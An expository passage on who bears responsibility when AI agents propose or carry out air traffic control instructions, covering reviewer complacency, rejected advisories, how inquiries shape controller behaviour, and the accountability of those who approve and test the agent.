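Having several reviewers does not necessarily help. If three people each catch half of all bad recommendations, and they check independently, one bad recommendation in eight gets through. But half get through if the last two reviewers assume that the first has already checked. All three have then approved the bad recommendation, and each can blame someone else.

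Responsibility looks simpler when an agent proposes turns to a controller, because the controller issues the instruction and is accountable for keeping aircraft separated. A controller who accepts an unsound advisory has therefore issued an unsafe instruction. But a controller who rejects a sound one and then has an accident may be in a worse position, because the log will contain the solution they rejected. No such record exists when controllers work without an agent.

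How inquiries treat these cases will influence how controllers behave. If investigators hold every rejected advisory against the controller, agreeing with the agent becomes safer for the controller's career, and the human check weakens. If they blame only those who accept bad advice, controllers have a reason to reject anything unfamiliar. It would be fairer to ask what the controller could have known at the time and how long they had to find out. This requires a record of what the display showed. The service should also count refusals that prevented harm.

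Holding the controller responsible is harder to justify when the agent acts by itself. In the Delft experiment, controllers paid less attention to the flights they had delegated, although they were still responsible for them. A rule that makes the supervisor responsible for everything does not give that person the time or information to prevent an error. The people who approve the agent, set its warning times and decide how many aircraft one person supervises have more control over both. After Überlingen and the Potomac collision, investigators examined staffing, management and airspace design as well as the controllers' actions. An inquiry into an agent's error would also have to examine who had tested the agent, what they knew about its weaknesses, and whether they had told the controllers.
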